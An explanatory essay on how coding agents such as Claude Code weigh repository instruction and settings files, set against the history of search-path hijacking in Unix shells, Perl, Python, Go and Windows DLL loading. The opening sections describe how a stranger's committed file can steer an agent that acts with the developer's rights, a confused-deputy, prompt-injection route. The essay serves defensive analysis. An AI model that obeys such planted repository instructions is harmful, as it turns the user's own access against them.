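# Which instructions win when a coding agent reads a repository's files, and how that order is hijacked

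## How files in a repository come to direct a coding agent

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to do programming work. The user types a request, say to fix a failing test, and the agent searches the code, edits files, runs the test and keeps going until it passes. Claude Code (from Anthropic), Codex (from OpenAI), Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI are among the best known. Coding agents spread quickly, and Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, estimated that 15 to 20% of projects on the code-sharing site GitHub had adopted them to some extent in 2025.

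An agent usually works inside a repository, the folder that holds a project's code and its history. Many repositories now contain files meant for the agent, such as notes on how to build the project, lists of commands it may run without asking, and names of extra programs to start. Anyone who can write to the repository can therefore influence a program that runs on somebody else's computer. Shells, Windows programs, text editors and package managers have all had the same problem. They looked for code or configuration in places that a stranger could write to, and their maintainers had to decide which places to stop searching, which to search last, and when to ask the user.

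### The loop and its privileges

Robbes and colleagues define an agent as a language model that runs in a loop towards a goal and has tools for acting on its surroundings. One turn of the loop goes like this:

1. The program around the model, known as the harness, sends the model everything that has happened so far. At the start that is little more than the task.
2. The harness looks through the reply for tool calls, such as a request to read a file or run a shell command.
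3. It carries out the calls. For sensitive ones it may ask the user first.
4. It adds the reply and the results to the record and goes round again, unless the reply marks the task as finished.

The model's context is the text it receives on each turn. The model produces text and the harness acts on it, so the model never accesses the disk directly.

The harness acts with the user's own rights. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the agent can run any command the user could, including build tools, package managers and scripts. It can therefore also reach any passwords and keys available to those tools. The permission mode determines which actions need the user's approval. In manual mode, Claude Code asks before editing files or running shell commands. In auto mode, the default for terminal sessions in recent versions, a classifier reviews most actions in the background and blocks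 risky ones, so a command can run without a human having read it.

### One session, from clone to first edit

Suppose a developer clones a repository (copies it from a site such as GitHub), starts Claude Code in the new folder and asks it to fix a login bug. The harness reads settings files from the developer's home directory or employer and from the repository. It holds back some of the repository's settings until the developer answers a trust prompt, the question a tool asks before it lets a folder's files take effect.

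The harness also assembles the context. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* walks through a session of this kind, with representative sizes in tokens (words or pieces of words):

| What enters the context, in order | Who wrote it | Tokens |
| :- | :- | -: |
| System prompt | Anthropic | 4,200 |
| Notes from earlier sessions | The model | 680 |
| Working directory, operating system and the like | The harness | 280 |
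| Names of extra tools | Whoever made the tools | 120 |
| One-line descriptions of skills, which are folders of instructions for particular tasks | Whoever wrote the skills | 450 |
| Personal instruction file | The developer | 320 |
| Project instruction file | Whoever can commit to the repository | 1,800 |
| The request | The developer | 45 |

The project's file is forty times as long as the request. The developer's terminal shows only the request, not the rest of what the agent loads.

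The model first reads the file that handles logins, which adds another 2,400 tokens. Reading files can also bring in more instructions. After the model reads a second file, the harness adds a 380-token rule that the project has tied to a folder the model has read from. The terminal shows a one-line notice that the rule loaded, but not its text. Instruction files in subfolders load in much the same way, once the model opens a file near them. So the developer can't list all the instructions in force by looking at the top folder before starting.

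When the model edits the login code, a hook runs Prettier, a program that tidies formatting. A hook is a command listed in a settings file. Because it is listed there, the agent program runs it at a set moment without the model calling it.

### Two kinds of project file

Rules and hooks can both come from project files, which are files in a repository that change how a tool behaves when someone runs it there. They take effect in completely different ways, and most of what follows depends on that difference.

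A settings file is structured data that the harness applies directly. It covers permissions, environment variables and commands to start, including hooks and local MCP servers, which are programs that give the agent extra tools through the Model Context Protocol. The file is read by ordinary program code, which can enforce an order of precedence. If a rule in the file forbids reading a file of passwords, the harness blocks the read even if the model attempts it.

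An instruction file is plain-language guidance that the harness puts into the model's context. Anthropic describes its own instruction files as "context, not enforced configuration". The model considers the instructions along with everything else in its context and usually follows them, more reliably when they are short and concrete, but no program checks that it did.

The file names differ from tool to tool. Galster, Abubakar and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering for Agentic AI Coding Tools*, catalogued them for five agents in February 2026, and Claude Code has since learned to read AGENTS.md as well:

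| Agent | Main instruction files | Settings file |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Code | CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md | .claude/settings.json |
| Codex | AGENTS.md | .codex/config.toml |
| Cursor | AGENTS.md, .cursor/rules/ | .cursor/cli.json |
| GitHub Copilot | .github/copilot-instructions.md, AGENTS.md | None in the repository; teams use GitHub's website |
| Gemini CLI | GEMINI.md | .gemini/settings.json |

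Galster and colleagues also found that, of 2,853 open-source repositories that configured an agent, 2,586 (about 91%) had at least one general instruction file such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, which was often the only configuration. Only 158 had skills. The most common kind of project file is therefore one for which no program enforces an order of precedence.

Instruction files can do harm even though they are only text. A sentence in one can lead the model to request a command, which the harness will run if the settings and permission mode allow it. Instructions steer the agent within the limits that the settings impose.

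### Tabs, spaces and a company rule

For example, a developer, a project's maintainers and the developer's employer might each want different indentation. The developer likes tabs and has written that in a personal file. The maintainers want two spaces and have committed a file with that instruction. The employer wants four spaces in all its code and has put a file with that rule on every company machine.

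Suppose first that indentation is a key in a settings file. A program looks for settings files in a sequence of places, called its search order, and many programs stop at the first match. Claude Code checks every place, so it can find three values for one key. It then needs precedence, the rule that decides which of several conflicting values or instructions takes effect. If the company's file ranks above the project's, and the project's above the person's, Claude Code always uses four spaces. Without the company's file, it uses two. The winning value overrides the others, which means they have no effect.

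Anthropic's *Settings files and precedence* gives the example of a setting that shows one-line tips while the model is busy. If a team file turns the tips on, it overrides the developer's general preference to have them off. The developer can still turn them off for that one project with a private file. An organisation can also deploy managed settings, which users and projects cannot override. If those turn the tips on, the developer's own files cannot turn them off.

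Lists usually work differently. Claude Code merges them, so each file can add entries but can't remove another file's. If the developer, the project and the company each name a folder that the agent must not read, all three folders are off limits. Merging prohibitions can only restrict the agent further, whereas merging permissions can only give it more freedom, and a single permissive file is enough to do that. This is one reason for Claude Code not to apply the permissions in a committed file until the user trusts the folder.

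When the same three preferences are written as sentences in instruction files, the model receives all of them. Claude Code joins the files into one text, with the company's first, then the developer's, then the project's. Anthropic says that when a personal rule conflicts with a project rule, "Claude may follow either one". A later position in the text may well influence the model, but no code makes the last sentence or the company's sentence win. Any precedence comes from the model's training. A company that wants to guarantee four-space indentation should therefore run a formatter from a hook in its managed settings, which will correct the indentation whatever the model wrote.

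### Why the project usually outranks the person

Giving the project's file precedence over a developer's personal file is a sensible default for a team. Teammates want the agent to behave the same way for all of them, and Anthropic advises teams to commit a settings file so that everyone who clones the repository gets the same permissions, hooks and plugins. The project's file also tends to suit the code better, because the maintainers know which command runs the tests and which folder holds the request handlers, while a developer writes a personal file once, with no particular project in mind. Anthropic stated the principle in an earlier version of its documentation: "more specific scopes take precedence".

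The company rule breaks that principle, since it is the least specific of the three yet overrides the other two. It wins because the employer has authority over the machine. Between the other two, the narrower file wins because its author probably knows more.

Someone who knows more about a project may still mean harm to the person who clones it, so the author of the most specific file may be the least trusted person involved. This hardly matters among colleagues, because the maintainers and the developer work for the same employer. But developers also clone strangers' libraries to look into bugs, and open proposed changes from contributors they have never met. A stranger's project file has the same name, location and rank as a colleague's would. In a hijack, an attacker exploits that rank by placing a file or instruction where a program will select it under its search order or precedence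 rule.

### The confused deputy

This situation is known in computer security as the confused deputy problem, after Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*. The paper describes an accident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler in a system directory and gave it permission to write to any file there so that it could record statistics. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The user didn't have permission to overwrite that file, but the compiler did, so it wrote the debugging output there and destroyed the billing records.

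Hardy traced the fault to the compiler's having two sources of authority, the user who ran it and the licence on its home directory, with no way to indicate which it meant to use for a given write. A confused deputy is a program with its own authority that someone without that authority can steer. Checking for the billing file's name would have missed other sensitive files, and banning the whole directory would have blocked legitimate requests. Tymshare added a way for the compiler to "switch hats" between its two authorities, but soon found programs that needed more than two. Hardy preferred to replace file names with capabilities, tokens that both identify a file and carry permission to use it. Users could then hand over only the access they had themselves.

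A coding agent fits the description closely. It holds the developer's authority, and a stranger with no account on the developer's machine can steer it through a file. The agent is worse off than the compiler in one respect, because the model receives the developer's request and the stranger's file as one run of text, and the resulting tool call does not record which of them prompted it. The compiler had separate code for statistics and for debugging output, so a programmer could go through it and assign each write to an authority.

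Hardy also remarked that the code for debugging output was correct when it was written and became wrong when the staff added the licence. Similarly, a repository's text file of advice to contributors was safe to open until coding agents, and not only people, began acting on it.

### Untrusted places on a search path

MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, keeps a catalogue of common software weaknesses, and two of its entries cover programs that search a list of places, in order, for the files they need. In *CWE-426*, "Untrusted Search Path", the attacker controls the list and can point the program somewhere new. In *CWE-427*, "Uncontrolled Search Path Element", the list is fixed but the attacker can write to one of the places on it. Both entries warn that people often confuse the two. The examples under CWE-427 include programs that look for their configuration file in the current working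 directory. A coding agent does nearly the same thing when someone starts it inside a cloned repository.

An agent that looks for project files in a stranger's repository is mostly a case of CWE-427, since the vendor chose which locations the agent searches and included the repository. It is closer to CWE-426 if a project file can change where the agent searches later, for example by setting an environment variable that holds a search path. MITRE's standard advice is to hard-code the search path to locations known to be safe and remove unsafe ones such as the current directory. Agents can follow this advice only partly, because the vendor included the repository on purpose, and an agent that ignored every project file would lose the shared behaviour that teams commit those files to get.

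Cases as far apart as a Unix shell and a folder of skills become comparable with three questions put to each.

1. *Who can write to the place searched?* For a private repository it may be a dozen colleagues. For a fresh clone it is whoever published the code, plus everyone whose changes they accepted.
2. *Who chose to search it?* It could be the vendor, through a default that the user has never heard of, or the user, by starting the tool in that folder or answering a trust prompt. Sometimes a file that the program found a moment earlier made the choice. A vendor can change a default for everyone with one update, whereas a choice left to users depends on what each of them understood when asked.
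3. *What may the thing found there do?* It may set the indentation, or add a paragraph to the model's context. It may also start a program with all of the user's rights before the user has typed a word.

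## The current directory on the search paths of Unix shells and programming languages

This problem arose early in the Unix shell, the program that reads typed commands and runs them. Most commands are files, so when someone types `ls` to list a folder's contents, the shell has to find a file of that name. It uses PATH, an environment variable (a named value that a program passes to the programs it starts) that lists directories. The shell searches them in order and runs the first match. If the typed name contains a slash, as in `/bin/ls`, the shell skips the search and runs that file.

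PATH appeared in the shell of Seventh Edition Unix in 1979, as Cox recounts in *Command PATH security in Go* (2021). Its default value put the current directory, written as a dot, ahead of the system directories `/bin` and `/usr/bin`. According to *Exploiting environment variables*, a University of Pisa teaching text, the designers expected users to be programmers who wanted to run their own programs, and they searched the system's directory second so that a system program would not hide a user's program of the same name. The argument for ranking a project's settings above a developer's is similar, since the nearest file probably suits the work best.

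On a shared computer, though, the nearest file may belong to someone else. Any user could put a program called `ls` in their home directory or in `/tmp`, which everyone can write to. Anyone else who moved into that directory and typed `ls` would run the planted program with the permissions of their own account. Grampp and Morris warned of this in their 1984 paper *UNIX Operating System Security*. The danger was greatest for an administrator logged in as root, the account with unrestricted access, because the program could then take over the machine.

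Users were arguing about the default before that paper came out, in a Usenet discussion titled *Security and $PATH* in the summer of 1983. Harris (1983) called dot-first "an almost universal practice". The AT&T systems Harris knew already left the dot out of root's path. Other users could change their own paths, and Harris thought anyone who felt "very security-conscious" should. Borman (1983) defended dot-first for the 3,000 students at St. Olaf College, most of them new to computers. Without it, a student who had written a program called `mail` for an assignment would type `mail`, get the system's mail program, and have no idea why. The college therefore gave the riskiest order to its least experienced users. Its system programmers, who understood paths, moved the dot to the end when they worked as root.

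Convenience continued to outweigh security for years. sctse (1989), in *security hole in athena default $path*, reported that a new default start-up file at MIT still put the current directory first on the search path, five years after Grampp and Morris described the risk.

### Moving the dot to the end

When the dot comes last in the search path, the shell finds the real `ls` before it looks in the current directory, and a student can still run a program there by typing its name, unless a system command has the same name. Wagoner (1986), in *Secure PATH*, agreed with another poster that this was almost as safe as removing the dot and much less trouble. Wagoner argued that nobody would run a strangely named program they had found in somebody else's directory.

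Putting the current directory (".") last in the search path does not protect users who mistype a command. If the shell doesn't find the misspelled name in the other directories, it looks in the current one. University of Pennsylvania's *What's wrong with having '.' in your $PATH ?* therefore calls dot-last only "slightly better", since an attacker can leave programs named after common typing errors in public directories. Varney claimed to have broken into a system this way in *Mysterious security hole*, a 1991 Usenet post. The same attack works when a user correctly types a command that isn't installed.

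An experiment at Bell Labs gives some idea of how much the position mattered in practice. In *Experience with Viruses on UNIX Systems*, Duff (1989) describes planting a small self-copying program, harmless apart from slowing things down, in directories that other people searched for commands. Most were private directories that their owners had left open to everybody, so the dot was not involved, but the search order worked the same way.

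In May 1987 Duff gave the program a name that users would run only if they typed it when their working directory had no file of that name. After seven weeks nobody had run it. On the same machine, he then put an infected copy of `echo`, a standard command, in two directories that several users' shells searched before `/bin`. Within four weeks it had run three times and infected four more files. In September, on the laboratory's busiest machine, he put copies in 48 writable directories that users' shells searched before `/bin`. The program spread to 11 more files that day and 25 the next. One of those was a standard command that an automatic system then sent to 45 other computers. Only 4 of the 48 users noticed the tampering with their directories, and they accepted answers such as "I'll tell you later".

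This was one informal experiment, and the name that failed was not chosen to match a likely typing error. Still, the result is consistent with both sides of the argument. Moving the dot to the end of the search order makes an attack far less likely to work on any given day, because a file there runs only after a rare event. An attacker who can wait, or who guesses the right typing error, may still succeed.

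Essentially all modern Unix distributions leave the dot out of a new user's PATH, according to Cox. To run a program in the current directory, the user types two extra characters, as in `./program`. Harris found this a pain in 1983 but had got into the habit. The older compromise still appears in Oracle's *Setting the PATH Variable*, part of the Solaris 11.4 manual, which describes a search path with the dot last for ordinary users and no dot for root.

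### Programs with more rights than their caller

Removing the dot from the search path protects users from files that strangers leave in a directory. It doesn't protect a program that the attacker runs, such as one of Unix's many setuid programs. A setuid program runs with its owner's rights, often root's, no matter who starts it. It needs those rights for jobs such as changing a password, but a caller can get it to misuse them, as happened with the Tymshare compiler.

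Suppose a setuid program runs `grep`, a text-search command, by name. It inherits its environment, including PATH, from the person who started it. That person can put their own directory first in PATH, and the program will then run, as root, whatever is called `grep` in that directory. In MITRE's terms this is CWE-426, because the attacker controls the search path itself, whereas the dot in PATH is CWE-427. *Exploiting environment variables* points out that an attacker relying on the dot has to wait for a victim to enter the right directory and type the right command, while someone attacking a setuid program controls nearly everything around it and can try as often as they like.

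The early advice was to avoid the search path. In a 1984 Bell Labs report quoted by Coopersmith (2025) in */bin/sh*, James Allen advised that setuid programs should not run anything "whose name does not begin with a slash" and, with one exception, should not start shells at all. Starting a shell was risky even with a full path, because the 1979 shell also inherited a variable that set which characters separate words. A hostile caller could change that variable so that the shell parsed the path incorrectly. The POSIX standard for Unix systems later required shells to reset the variable when they start.

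Cleaning up variables one at a time works only for the variables somebody thought to include. Sudo, a program that lets permitted users run single commands as root, instead gives the command a new, minimal environment by default, according to the manual that Arch Linux publishes. Its `secure_path` option also replaces the caller's PATH for every command with a list of directories, which the administrator writes in a file that ordinary users cannot change.

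The option also caused trouble for a user of Gentoo, a Linux distribution that had built it into its copy of sudo. The user added two directories of scripts to the system's PATH, but sudo returned "command not found". The failure was harder to explain because the manual said the option was off by default. Debian had also built a fixed path into the program, and in 2011 moved it into the settings file that it ships, where administrators could see and edit it. *sudo changeset 15310:564699389bb8* (Miller, 2024) switched the option on in sudo's own default settings file in June 2024, thirteen years after Debian's move, but left it off in the program itself. Administrators who write their own settings file from scratch still have to turn it on.

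Shared libraries, which are files of code that programs load as they start, have their own search order. On Linux, the variable `LD_LIBRARY_PATH` adds directories to the front of it. The loader, which fetches the libraries, ignores that variable for every program that runs setuid, so the protection doesn't depend on programmers knowing about the variable.

The loader can do this because it can detect that the user who started the program is not the user whose rights the program holds. A coding agent and its commands run with the developer's own rights, so there is no such difference to detect. In 2026, researchers found that a project setting could change an agent's own command path, and the operating system could not use that check to reject the new value.

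### The same flaw in four languages

Programming languages have search orders too. When a program loads a module (a file of ready-made code) by name, the language's runtime searches a list of directories for it. Some runtimes had the current directory on that list, or searched it for other commands to run.

| Language | What it searched for | Where the current directory stood | What changed |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
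| Ruby | Modules | Last | Removed in 1.9.2 (August 2010) |
| Perl | Modules | Last | Removed in 5.26 (May 2017) |
| Python | Modules | First, in some ways of starting it | Default kept; options to leave it out since 3.4 (2014) and 3.11 (2022) |
| Go | Other commands | First on Windows; on Unix, wherever PATH put it | Refused since 1.19 (August 2022) |

Ruby's release notes covered the change in one line, with an instruction to use `require_relative` instead. That command looks for a file relative to the file that calls it, regardless of the user's current directory. The same release stopped Ruby on Windows from searching the current directory first for commands, twelve years before Go did anything similar by default.

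The change broke programs. Bharat, in *Require behavior change from 1.8.7 p299 to 1.9.2 p0*, complained that it was "causing all the 'old' Ruby 1.8.x programs to break" and asked for a setting to undo it. When another user reported the new behaviour as a bug on Ruby's tracker, the developer Yusuke Endoh closed the report, explaining that the change was intentional and made for security. Some programmers added the current directory back to the load path, and rodreegez (2012), in *Ruby 1.9.2 Load paths*, passed on a warning that this recreated the security hole.

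Perl is the most instructive of the four because its search path already had the dot at the end. People who defended dot-last for shells relied on users seldom typing a name that doesn't exist, but programs routinely and deliberately look up missing names. Many Perl modules try to load an optional module and carry on if the search fails. Storable, a module for saving data, does this with a logging module called Log::Agent. On a machine without Log::Agent, the search always reached the current directory. If someone ran such a program in `/tmp`, Perl would load any file of the right name that another user had left there. The public catalogue of security flaws lists this as CVE-2016-1238.

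In an April 2016 discussion of the flaw in Perl, one participant argued that changing 2 modules was much simpler than changing 124 scripts. The maintainers first tried a narrow repair in versions 5.22.3 and 5.24.1, which removed the current directory from the search path inside a number of modules and bundled scripts but did not change the language's general rule. Gentoo's *Dot In INC Removal* describes the resulting breakage as "effectively nil". The repair did not cover `base`, a widely used module that treats every name it receives as optional, because the maintainers could not find a safe change to it in time for 5.24.1. Travers had tested an earlier attempt and, in *base.pm broken in Perl 5.24.1 rc2*, asked the maintainers to "fix it properly or not at all", predicting that the attempt would break a great deal of software.

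Perl fixed the problem properly in version 5.26 by removing the current directory (`.`) from its default search list. The change mainly affected installation. Many packages on CPAN, Perl's public archive, load their own installation helpers from the current directory, so *How removing . from @INC is about to break CPAN* (2016) predicted that their installers would fail almost immediately. The maintainers added an environment variable, `PERL_USE_UNSAFE_INC`, that restores the dot, and planned to have the installation tools set it. Packagers at GNU also found that SWIG, a tool for connecting programming languages, no longer built. According to SureSupport's *Perl users*, a web host removed the dot from its servers only in February 2019 and let any customer restore it by creating an empty file.

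One participant in the 2016 discussion had opposed the variable because anyone who wanted the dot could already add it by other means. The objection has some force, since the variable applies to every Perl script that starts with it set. Someone who sets it permanently to get one old script working makes all the others vulnerable again. Without the variable, though, the maintainers would have had to choose between a broken archive and another delay.

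Python also puts the current directory on its module search path, although *What happened to . in @INC* (2016) says that Ruby was the only scripting language besides Perl to have done so. When Python starts interactively or runs a module by name, it puts the current directory first, ahead of its own standard library. When it runs a script, it puts the script's own directory there instead. Python's isolated mode, added in version 3.4, leaves out that entry and the user's personal modules, and ignores Python's environment variables. Version 3.11 added an option that leaves out only the first entry, and an environment variable, `PYTHONSAFEPATH`, with the same effect. Python 3.11 kept the old default, so these options don't protect people who haven't heard of them.

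### Go's refusal to guess

Go's `go get` command downloaded and built other people's packages, but it was not supposed to run their code. To build a package with parts written in C, it started a C compiler. As a precaution, it looked for the compiler from the directory where the user had typed the command. But it also started a helper program inside the downloaded package's directory, and the helper looked for the compiler again. On Windows, this second search began in the package's directory, so a package could run its own code by including a file with the compiler's name. A researcher who goes by RyotaK reported the flaw, and the Go team fixed it in January 2021.

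Cox considered whether the helper was wrong to search from an untrusted directory or wrong to accept anything from the current directory at all. The team decided that both were mistakes and fixed both. They changed `go get` to give the helper the compiler's full path, and they made Go's own tools refuse any program found through the current directory. Cox's point about intent applies well beyond Go. A person who types a command might want the copy in the current directory, but hardly anyone wants that for a program that their command starts indirectly.

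The refusal did not reach everyone's programs until Go 1.19. At least one user objected in the Go discussion that their tools deliberately put an executable in the current directory, and that the change would "break valid use cases". As a compromise, Go still runs the old search, but if it finds the program in the current directory, it returns an error instead of skipping to the next match. The programmer can see exactly what happened and override the refusal with a couple of extra lines at that point in the code. A general switch can also override it, but according to the documentation, which PocketBase reproduces, the switch is temporary and a later version may remove it.

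I think this is the best of the four fixes.

The programmer can see from the error what happened. Each exception applies to only one place in a program, whereas Perl's variable applies to every script started with it set.

### Safe defaults, safe options and what stayed open

Perl had offered a safe option long before 5.26. According to documentation that AlmaLinux carries, older versions dropped the dot whenever someone turned on taint mode, a setting for scripts that handle untrusted data. The flaw in Storable affected everyone who had not turned it on. Harris's 1983 advice to the security-conscious and Python's options today also protect only people who choose to use them, and those people mostly know about the danger already. Borman's 3,000 students did not know about it, so only a change of default would have protected them.

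Options were more useful as a step towards a new default. Go's developers published their stricter search in January 2021 as a separate package for programmers to adopt and debate, and made it the standard behaviour nineteen months later. Perl's maintainers turned on the removal of the current directory from the search path in a development version, Perl 5.25.11, before they released 5.26. The development version also warned about one kind of file loading that the change would affect.

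Where removing the dot became the default, it closed the original hole, but the current directory can return to PATH by accident. An empty entry in PATH also means the current directory, at least in traditional shells. *Exploiting environment variables* gives the example of a start-up file that builds PATH from another variable. The user later uninstalls the software and deletes that variable, which leaves an empty entry at the front of PATH.

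Other writable directories on the search path can be as dangerous as the current directory. In *SUMMARY*, a 1992 exchange among administrators of Sun computers, one administrator had found a fake `ls` after a break-in. A respondent pointed out that it would work only if root's path listed `/etc` before the system's command directories. Duff's 48 directories posed the same kind of problem, and Duff advised keeping every generally writable directory off the search path.

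An attacker can also ask an administrator to run a malicious program. In *slaying Gould dragon with a wooden horse*, a 1986 discussion of an attack on a Gould computer, one participant argued that fixing the search path would have achieved nothing, because the attacker could have asked the administrator to look at a homework program that kept failing. Another replied that the actual attack had required both a path that began with the current directory and an administrator who readily used standard commands as root in a user's directory. The second argument is stronger, because removing the current directory from the path makes it safe to type `ls` in a stranger's directory. An attacker then has to persuade the administrator to run something unfamiliar, which the administrator can refuse.

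## The Windows search order for shared libraries

On Unix, the dot in PATH was dangerous only when someone typed a command in a folder that a stranger could write to. On Windows, opening even a harmless document in such a folder could be dangerous because of the other files there.

Windows programs keep much of their code in shared libraries, called dynamic-link libraries (DLLs). Microsoft (2010), in Security Advisory 2269637, gives the example of Comdlg32, which any program can use to show the standard window for opening a file. Each program's file lists some of the libraries it needs, and Windows loads those as the program starts. A program can also request a library later by calling LoadLibrary.

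If a program gives the full path of a shared library, Windows loads the file at that path. If it gives only a name, Windows searches a list of folders and loads the first match. Check Point Research notes in *10 Years of DLL Hijacking, and What We Can Do to Prevent* (2024) that Windows checks only the name. The library's code runs as soon as it loads, with the rights of the person using the program.

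Windows skips the search if a library of that name is already in memory, or if the name is on the list of Known DLLs, for which Windows always uses its own copy. According to Chen, in *The Known DLLs Balancing Act*, Microsoft created that list for speed, not as a security feature.

### Two lookups under two search orders

David LeBlanc, a Microsoft security engineer, described the original search order in *DLL Preloading Attacks* in 2008. That order dated from DOS, which had no separate users and so no need to guard against files another user might have left in a folder. A setting called SafeDllSearchMode later moved the current directory from second place to fifth. Microsoft's *Dynamic-link library search order* still lists this later order for ordinary desktop programs.

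| Place | Original order | With SafeDllSearchMode |
| :- | :- | :- |
| 1 | The application's folder | The application's folder |
| 2 | **Current directory** | System directory |
| 3 | System directory | 16-bit system directory |
| 4 | 16-bit system directory | Windows directory |
| 5 | Windows directory | **Current directory** |
| 6 | Folders in PATH | Folders in PATH |

When a user double-clicks a document, Windows opens it in the associated program and usually makes the document's folder that program's current directory. That folder may be on a stranger's server.

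Suppose an attacker shares a folder that contains an ordinary report and two hostile libraries, `common.dll` and `extra.dll`. The user's machine has a genuine `common.dll` in the system directory, but no genuine `extra.dll` anywhere. The user double-clicks the report, and the word processor tries to load both libraries by name. Neither is in the word processor's folder or already in memory.

Under the original order, Windows handles both lookups the same way. It finds nothing in the word processor's folder, so it tries the current directory next and loads the attacker's file from there, without reaching the genuine `common.dll`.

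With SafeDllSearchMode on, the lookups differ:

- *`common.dll`*: Windows tries the word processor's folder, then the system directory, where it finds the genuine file and stops.
- *`extra.dll`*: Windows tries the word processor's folder and all three system locations without success. It then tries the current directory and loads the attacker's file, three steps later than before.

Moving the current directory later in the search order protects a library name only if a trusted folder ahead of it has a file with that name. Likewise, an organisation's managed settings for a coding agent override a project's values only for the keys the organisation has set.

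Windows programs often try to load missing libraries, just as Perl modules do. Some developers tried to load a library just to find out which version of Windows was running, a habit that Microsoft's *Secure loading of libraries to prevent DLL preloading attacks* strongly discourages. ACROS Security (2010), a Slovenian company, found a similar mistake in Microsoft's own software: PowerPoint, Word and Excel 2010 each tried to load a library that existed on no Windows computer. ACROS guessed that Microsoft had planned to add the libraries later. In November 2010, Microsoft changed Office so that it no longer tried to load them.

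### The reports of 2000 and the new default

In *Double clicking on MS Office documents*, Guninski (2000) reported on 18 September that Office 2000 would load certain libraries from the folder of a document the user double-clicked, even if the folder was on another computer. The Microsoft Security Response Center (2000) replied the same day that there was no "compelling exploit scenario". Its staff had found that opening a document from the web browser or an email did not trigger the flaw. The victim had to open it from Windows Explorer or the Run command, and the attack failed if another program had already loaded the genuine library. They argued that an attacker who could persuade someone to download a hostile library had easier ways to do harm.

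Kopacka (2000) replied the next day that someone who downloads a ZIP file of documents will probably extract everything into one folder and open a document without looking at the other files. The user never knowingly downloads a program. Ten years later, Microsoft listed emailed ZIP files as a way to carry out the attack.

Microsoft introduced SafeDllSearchMode as an option in Windows 2000. Savill (2002), in *Windows XP and 2000 Tips & Tricks UPDATE, August 19, 2002*, told administrators how to turn it on in Service Pack 3. LeBlanc's post says the option came with Service Pack 4, but Savill was writing just after Service Pack 3 came out. The safer order became the default in Windows Server 2003 and in Windows XP Service Pack 2, released in 2004. Howard (2003), in *Development Impacts of Security Changes in Windows Server 2003*, said XP got it in Service Pack 1, but LeBlanc and Microsoft's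 *Dynamic-Link Library Security* both say Service Pack 2. Windows 2000 never got the new default, and in 2009 Microsoft was still telling its users to turn the setting on by hand.

LeBlanc thought the new order had mostly solved the problem, because Windows now found its own libraries before it reached the current directory. LeBlanc also warned that if a library was missing from the earlier locations, Windows could still load an attacker's copy from the current directory.

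### The wave of August 2010

An attack on Internet Explorer showed that a stranger's file could get into the current directory without the user going anywhere unusual. Internet Explorer used the desktop as its current directory, and a flaw in Apple's Safari let websites drop files there. An attacker could use Safari to put a library on the desktop and wait for Internet Explorer to load it. Apple stopped the downloads, and Microsoft changed the calls that the attack had used, as Microsoft's *MS09-014* (2009) describes. Microsoft also built a broader protection that removed the current directory from Internet Explorer's library search, but shipped it switched off because tests showed that it could break customers' applications.

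In August 2010 ACROS published a similar flaw in iTunes. If a user opened a media file from a shared folder, iTunes could load a hostile library from the same folder. Hours later the researcher HD Moore disclosed that he had found about 40 vulnerable applications, and ACROS decided to reveal its own findings. ACROS Security's *Binary Planting Update, Day 6* (2010) reported that the company had tested about 220 widely used applications since November 2008 and found about 90% of them vulnerable to a remote attack. By the end of the week, ACROS Security's *Releasing SHA-256 Hashes of Binary Planting Vulnerabilities* (2010) reported 396 flaws in loading libraries and another 127 in starting programs.

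ACROS had applied for a patent on ways to detect such flaws, so it had a commercial interest in the subject, and it kept the details private. Other counts were lower or harder to interpret. Moore told Dark Reading, in *Fixed iTunes Flaw Linked To Broad Set Of Vulnerabilities*, that perhaps 15 or 20 applications on a given desktop were likely affected. The academics Taeho Kwon and Zhendong Su had found more than 1,700 unsafe library loads, but ACROS noted that most seemed to need administrator rights to exploit. Kwon claimed that 19 could be exploited remotely. Even by the lower figures, an ordinary Windows computer probably had several vulnerable programs six years after the safer order became the default in XP.

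Microsoft issued Advisory 2269637 on 23 August about a class of flaws, without naming a faulty Microsoft product. Some applications relied on loading libraries from the current directory, so Microsoft couldn't remove it from the search in Windows "without breaking expected functionality", according to its *More information about the DLL Preloading remote attack vector* (2010). Instead it offered a tool with three levels of protection. The lowest blocked libraries from the current directory if that was a web folder, and the next blocked them from other remote folders too. The highest removed the current directory from the search. Administrators could make exceptions for individual programs.

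The tool did nothing until an administrator chose a level, so it helped only companies with attentive administrators. Microsoft's *An update on the DLL preloading remote attack vector* (2010) recommended the middle or highest level. The middle level stopped attacks over a network, and the highest also stopped those from a USB stick or an unpacked ZIP file, the case that Kopacka had described. One reader reported trouble with the address book in Outlook 2002, but otherwise Microsoft had seen little breakage.

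Microsoft and ACROS also disagreed about how much a victim had to do. Microsoft described someone visiting a malicious website, agreeing to open a folder on an unfamiliar server and double-clicking a file there. It argued that nobody should open files in such a folder, since attackers could easily disguise a program as a document. By November, ACROS said it could attack a user who visited a web page and clicked twice in arbitrary places.

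Most vendors were slow to fix the flaws. Ninety-seven days after its iTunes report, ACROS found that vendors had fixed 30 of 159 publicly known flaws (19%). They had also fixed 4 of 94 flaws that ACROS had kept private, probably by accident while redesigning their products. Microsoft kept adding to its advisory until May 2014, by which time the advisory listed 29 security bulletins for Microsoft's own software.

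### Full paths

Microsoft had advised developers for years to request each library by its full path. This works well for a single request because Windows looks in only one place, and the request fails if the file isn't there. That protects `extra.dll` as well as `common.dll`, provided that strangers can't write to the folder.

Even if a program gives the full path to a library, Windows searches by name for any other libraries that library depends on. The list of libraries in a program's own file also contains only names. And a program may not know where its libraries are. LeBlanc described developers who followed the advice to use full paths by calling SearchPath to find them. SearchPath was meant for documents and looked in the current directory second, so they ended up with a full path to the attacker's file.

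Large programs also have many library requests to check, and leaving even one uncorrected keeps the program vulnerable. ACROS thought Office probably contained tens of thousands of these requests, many of which received the library's name from another part of the code.

### Restricted search

Since the first service pack for Windows XP, a program has also been able to remove the current directory from the search for all its later requests by calling SetDllDirectory with an empty value. LeBlanc discovered this by experimenting, and then got Microsoft to document it. In October 2010, however, ACROS reported that a Windows bug in handling environment variables could be used to bypass the function, and that iTunes and Safari were open to attack again after Apple had fixed them.

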